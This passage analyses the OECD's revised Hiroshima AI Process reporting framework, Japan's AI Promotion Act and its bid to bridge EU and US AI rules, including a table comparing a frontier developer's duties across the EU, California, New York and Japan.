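On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version kept the seven sections but replaced most of the free text with a mix of multiple-choice and written answers. Model developers, application developers and deployers now get questions suited to their role. The OECD also added questions on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and linked the form to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI so organisations can name the ones they use.

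The OECD hoped that a simpler form would attract small and medium-sized companies. Such companies had struggled with version 1, often because they bought their models from someone else and could not answer questions about training data. Canada, which chaired the G7 in 2025, had also published a toolkit for smaller companies. It identified three of the Code's actions as especially hard for them: assessing risks before release, monitoring systems afterwards, and working with technical standards.

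Multiple-choice answers should make reports easier to compare. They do nothing about verification, and the OECD still publishes submissions without reviewing them.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, accept that version 2.0 is an improvement. They note that some answer options refer to specific areas of risk and that organisations can describe situations in which their systems might pose an intolerable risk. But they object that the OECD still does not ask organisations which risks they face or which measures address which risks. A company could describe its review board, red team and incident procedure, and readers still could not tell whether any of them would stop its model from helping someone build a weapon.

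Saeri and colleagues studied what companies disclose about AI risks without being asked. In public documents collected in early 2026, 71 of the world's 100 largest listed companies described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely connected it to a particular risk. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The study did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not listed, and it used only public documents, so it cannot show what companies do internally. As an alternative, Saeri and colleagues point to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, under which an organisation lists every control and justifies including or omitting it.

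The OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis. By the end of November, its list had 35 reports from 2026, 31 of them published on 2 October. Sixteen of the 25 earlier participants had reported again, apparently including Google, although its name is missing from the list. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had not updated their reports for more than 12 months.

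Nineteen organisations were new, including the Canadian model developer Cohere and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. France had no reports in 2025 but ten in 2026, the year it chaired the G7. Japan had eight in 2026 and the United States had seven. Participation seems to depend a good deal on which government is promoting the scheme. By the time version 2.0 was launched, 57 organisations had pledged to use it, but only about 20 of them had published a report by the end of November. Mistral AI was among those that had not.

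### Use in Japanese investigations

After the AI Promotion Act took full effect, Hiroki Habuka suggested in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* that the Reporting Framework "could potentially be utilized" when the government investigates advanced AI models. He did not set out a procedure. Using published reports would fit his expectation that officials would avoid burdening companies or demanding too much, because the reports would give officials a starting point without extra work for the companies. In the consultation on the Interim Report, Microsoft and others had asked for similar reuse.

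It is unclear whether the government has used the reports in this way, but the communications ministry has used them as teaching material. Its June 2026 guide draws on the version 1 reports to explain to new participants what each question is for and what a good answer might include.

In an investigation, officials could use a report to check, for example, whether a company claims to use outside testers, and then ask for the test results. The report would be less useful for finding out what went wrong with a particular model, since most organisations describe company-wide practices and the OECD tells them to leave out confidential information. Officials would have no report for Meta or xAI. Companies might also write more cautiously if they expected investigators to read their answers. NTT, for example, volunteered that it had no incentive scheme for finding vulnerabilities, and its lawyers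 might advise against disclosing that if the government could later use the report as evidence.

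## Japan's aim to be a bridge between the EU and US models, 2025 to 2026

A report under the Reporting Framework would save a company much more work if regulators outside Japan accepted it too. Supporters of the Hiroshima AI Process hope for something like this when they present Japan as a bridge between the EU's binding rules and the looser American approach. Calling Japan a bridge can mean that its own law is midway between the two, that the Hiroshima texts give both sides a shared vocabulary, or that Japanese diplomats can bring governments together. Japan has had the most success in bringing governments together, though mainly governments outside the G7.

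### Who calls Japan a bridge

The idea of Japan as a bridge comes more from commentators than from ministers. Ishiba spoke in December 2024 of a "model" for the world, and the government's summary of the AI Promotion Act repeats that aim. Being a model means having other countries copy Japan's approach, rather than connecting systems that stay different. His successor, Takaichi Sanae, came closer to the idea of a bridge in March 2026, when she told the Friends Group in a message that it was important to share "an interoperable ecosystem" that minimises the risks of AI (Takaichi, 2026, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*).

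The official term nearest to "bridge" is 結節点, a nexus or junction. Japan's Cabinet Office used it in a mid-2026 draft revision of the AI Basic Plan, which sets out the aim of making Japan a nexus for the world's AI innovation. The Cabinet Office was referring to cooperation between countries' AI industries and to technical standards that let different AI models work together. It did not describe Japan as standing between EU and US law.

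Analysts have been more explicit about how Japan could act as a bridge. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 paper on Japan's strategy, argues that Japan cannot set standards through market power as the United States can, or lead global standardisation as the EU can, so it has concentrated on getting other countries to agree on core principles. The paper suggests that Japan could use its "relatively neutral position" in the G7 to talk to the EU and the United States separately and encourage a consensus. In his later paper for CSIS, Habuka saw the potential for a "trusted nexus".

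In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, a World Economic Forum article, Callegari and Alaamer present the Hiroshima AI Process as one of the initiatives emerging "to bridge these divides", meaning both different national rules and unequal capacity between rich and poor countries. The Forum has a stake in the matter because in March 2025 it exchanged documents with the Japanese government on a project to promote the Code of Conduct, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Geneva's *Exchange of Documents with the World Economic Forum (WEF)* (2025).

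### The case for the claim

Habuka calls his version "pluralistic interoperability", in which countries keep their own values and legal systems but make their rules and standards as compatible as they can. He argues that Japan does not try to export a set of values, and he contrasts this approach with the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for NIST to remove references to diversity and climate change from its risk framework and aimed to promote American standards abroad along with American technology.

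His comparison with the EU shows how the two systems could be compatible. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business recommend much the same processes, so a company could use one set of internal procedures in both places. EU authorities can penalise a company for skipping a required process, while Japanese authorities generally act only if the outcome breaks an existing law.

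*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) gives broader support to the idea of a shared vocabulary. It compared the G7 members' rules and found "a high degree of interoperability" between them and the principles in the Code. The journal accepted the article in October 2024, before President Trump revoked the Biden order and Canada's AI bill lapsed. The article also recommended that the G7 develop a common vocabulary for AI governance, which suggests that the Code had not yet supplied one. Habuka wrote or co-wrote both this article and the argument for a nexus, so the two are not independent support for the claim.

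Others describe the Hiroshima AI Process as a "third way". Callegari and Alaamer take the label from the study *Japan's Hiroshima AI Process: A Third Way in Global AI Governance* and apply it to an approach that relies more on openness and responsible conduct than on enforcement. They consider it particularly useful for countries that have not yet built AI institutions, which can adopt the principles before they regulate.

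Yoshinaga (2025) makes a more modest case in *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, arguing that legally binding global rules are unlikely because countries differ too much in legal tradition, capacity and technology. Japan therefore favours "incremental convergence", in which governments gradually align their approaches through shared principles and learn from each other. She believes soft law works in Japan because companies fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support or stricter rules later. JEITA's objection to the Study Group applies here too, since many developers are foreign. Yoshinaga also accepts that the government may need stronger measures if voluntary compliance fails.

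### Where Japan's law sits

A comparison with South Korea makes it hard to argue that Japan is in the middle between the EU and the US. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares the two countries' laws with the EU's and describes South Korea's as the "middle course". Korean law requires companies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, provide human oversight and tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. The government can order corrections and impose fines of up to 30 million won, about $21,000. The EU's highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Japan's law has no fines and no high-impact category.

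The Forum thinks the Japanese law has some force. It cites Japanese press reports that the government could name companies involved in serious infringements, which could do real damage in a business culture that values reputation highly. But naming a company after an infringement is very different from requiring it to run tests beforehand.

Japan's ruling party, the Liberal Democratic Party, objects to the scale itself. Its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) proposes a shift from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust" through a combination of regulation, technical controls and public literacy. The longer Japanese version, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), treats the AI Promotion Act as a starting point and also asks for model evaluation, audits and traceability. The party has a point, since a country with few penalties could still have excellent evaluators, but companies still have to know which duties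 apply to them.

Agreement on principles does not remove the legal duties of companies that operate under both systems. In *Japan's New AI Act*, the law firm Bird & Bird advises these companies to adopt "a dual-track strategy", meeting the EU's detailed requirements first and then adjusting to Japanese guidance as it develops. The firm otherwise finds the two approaches more complementary than they look. CAIDP, although it belongs to the group of organisations that supports the Friends Group, told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It wanted them to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

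### One model in four places

Suppose that in January 2027 an American developer sells the same frontier model in the EU, California, New York and Japan. The developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million and used more than 10^26 operations to train the model. It is therefore subject to the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table lists the developer's main duties and what a Hiroshima report could contribute to each.

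| Place | Duty | Could a Hiroshima report help? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Keep technical documentation and publish a summary of training data | Very little; the report has less detail |
| EU | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Partly; it can describe methods, but the EU also requires the work itself |
| EU | Report serious incidents | No |
| California | Publish a safety framework | Yes, as a source of text |
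| California | Publish a transparency report for each new frontier model | Partly, if the Hiroshima report covers that model |
| California | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No |
| California | Protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York | Publish a safety framework | Yes, as a source of text |
| New York | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Japan | Cooperate with government measures | Yes, as a first answer to a request for information |
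| Japan | Follow the guidelines (voluntary) | Yes, as a public account of what the company does |

The developer's annual report to the OECD helps most where a law requires the developer to explain how it manages risk, because staff can reuse the report's descriptions of red-teaming, security and internal governance. It helps least with incident reporting, because an annual report can explain the company's incident procedure but can't serve as notice of an incident. If the developer lost control of the model and someone was seriously hurt, New York would require a report within three days, California within 15 days, and the EU without undue delay. Japan sets no deadline, though officials could ask for information under Article 16.

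No EU or US authority is known to accept a Hiroshima report as evidence of compliance. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can show compliance by following a code of practice or, once these are published, harmonised European standards. A developer that uses neither must show the European Commission by other adequate means that it complies. It could include its Hiroshima report as evidence, but the Commission would not have to treat the report as sufficient.

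California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks, and a developer could cite the Code in that description. The state can also recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but the law has no similar provision for G7 texts.

A developer that has done the work for the EU and California can therefore fill in the OECD's form and satisfy Japan's guidelines with little extra work, but one that starts with the form and the guidelines still has much more to do for the EU and California. The Hiroshima texts may have made the different sets of rules easier to compare, but complying with one set does not yet count as complying with another.

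### Changes in the EU and the United States

Both systems Japan hoped to connect have changed since the Study Group finished its work. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, ending the federal requirement that developers report their red-team results. At the Paris AI summit the following month, Vice President JD Vance strongly criticised the EU's digital and AI rules. CSIS's 2025 paper on Japan's strategy treated this both as a reason to doubt whether the G7 could still promote cooperation on AI governance and as a reason for Japan to act as coordinator.

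American states, including California, New York and Illinois, then passed binding rules of their own. The Illinois law, enacted in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Federal policy changed again on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

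The accord resembles Japanese soft law in that the companies made voluntary promises, but it also has deadlines and outside auditors, which Japan's guidelines lack. Congress may go further. In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer described three major bills that would let the government block dangerous models, though none had become law.

The EU moved the other way, at least on timing. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 put more weight on competitiveness and on making the AI Act simpler to apply. The National Law Review reported that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The developer in the example gains little from the delay, because its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The EU also banned apps that use AI to create fake nude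 images, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

In December 2024, a member of the Study Group called the contrast between a hard-law EU and a soft-law United States out of date. Two years later, that contrast is even less accurate. California law now places firmer duties on frontier developers than Japanese law does, so a country midway between the EU and California would need binding rules. Japan could still move in that direction. In the draft revision of the Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office proposed to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act as more capable systems appear and to use the Article 16 investigations more flexibly.

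### The Friends Group and Southeast Asia

Japan has attracted wide support beyond the G7. The Friends Group began in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, mostly OECD members. It had 58 by October 2025, 59 in November according to Japan's communications ministry, and 66 by March 2026. Later in 2026 Onishi, a parliamentary vice-minister, told the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that the group had about 70 members. The separate Partners' Community of companies and other organisations grew from 16 members in February 2025 to 38 in March 2026.

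The number of Friends Group members measures support for the principles but gives little indication of what governments do with them. *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries that support "the spirit" of the Hiroshima AI Process. Governments can join without passing a law, and organisations in some member countries cannot use the Reporting Framework.

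Officials, AI experts, international organisations and companies attended the group's first in-person meeting in Tokyo in February 2025. The main formal result of the second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026, was the group's Action Plan 2026. The plan was announced on the final day (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA’s attendance at the closing ceremony*, 2026). In her message to the meeting, Takaichi promised work on AI that reflects each country's language and culture, and on specialist training, joint research and safety. These promises are closer to development cooperation than to aligning regulations.

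The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a particular focus. Callegari and Alaamer report that participants at a 2025 meeting in Kuala Lumpur discussed how the Hiroshima AI Process supports ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap. Participants thought the process could help align governance, enable trusted data flows and run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. Some Southeast Asian governments have yet to decide what their rules will require, so a shared text can have more influence there than in Brussels or California.

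Japan also has commercial reasons for this work. In the draft Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office paired help on skills, infrastructure and governance in the Global South with support for Japanese companies selling AI there. It also planned projects through a Tokyo centre for the Global Partnership on AI's expert community. Combining aid with exports makes Japan less of a neutral go-between.

Japan has worked with the EU and the United States mostly bilaterally. Ishiba and Trump agreed in February 2025 to cooperate on AI and other critical technologies. In May, EU and Japanese officials meeting in Tokyo agreed to deepen their cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *EU and Japan deepen AI cooperation under new digital pact*. Japan's AI Safety Institute signed memorandums of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026, as listed on Japan AISI's *活動(International)*. These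 agreements give Japan useful contacts on both sides, but none is known to have produced a rule that both the EU and the United States accept.

In a 2026 speech, former digital minister Taira Masaaki called for international AI governance modelled on the control of nuclear weapons, with China taking part. He thinks an agreement among allies would not be enough. "Rules that bind only half the world do not balance it", he said, according to Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age*.

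### Security and the planned summit

By mid-2026 the Japanese government was paying more attention to security. In June it published a draft revision of the Basic Plan, six months after adopting the original. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* connects the revision to advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office proposed more staff and stronger technical capacity for the AI Safety Institute, active evaluation of high-performance models, and exchanges on testing and standards with the institute's American and British counterparts. It did not name an EU body among these partners.

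The Cabinet Office also proposed that Japan host an AI summit soon, and Onishi repeated the wish at the Global Dialogue. Takaichi raised it again on 9 November 2026, when she joined a French-hosted meeting on AI security by video link. According to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she urged governments to work together on cyberattacks and loss of control, because the effects cross borders. None of the three statements gave a date for the summit.

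A summit would let Japan bring EU and US officials together on a subject that now worries both. They could, for example, agree on a common format for reporting serious incidents. The Hiroshima texts lack one, and it would help the developer in the example. But Japan would be asking other governments for more than it requires at home, since the AI Promotion Act does not require developers to report such incidents.
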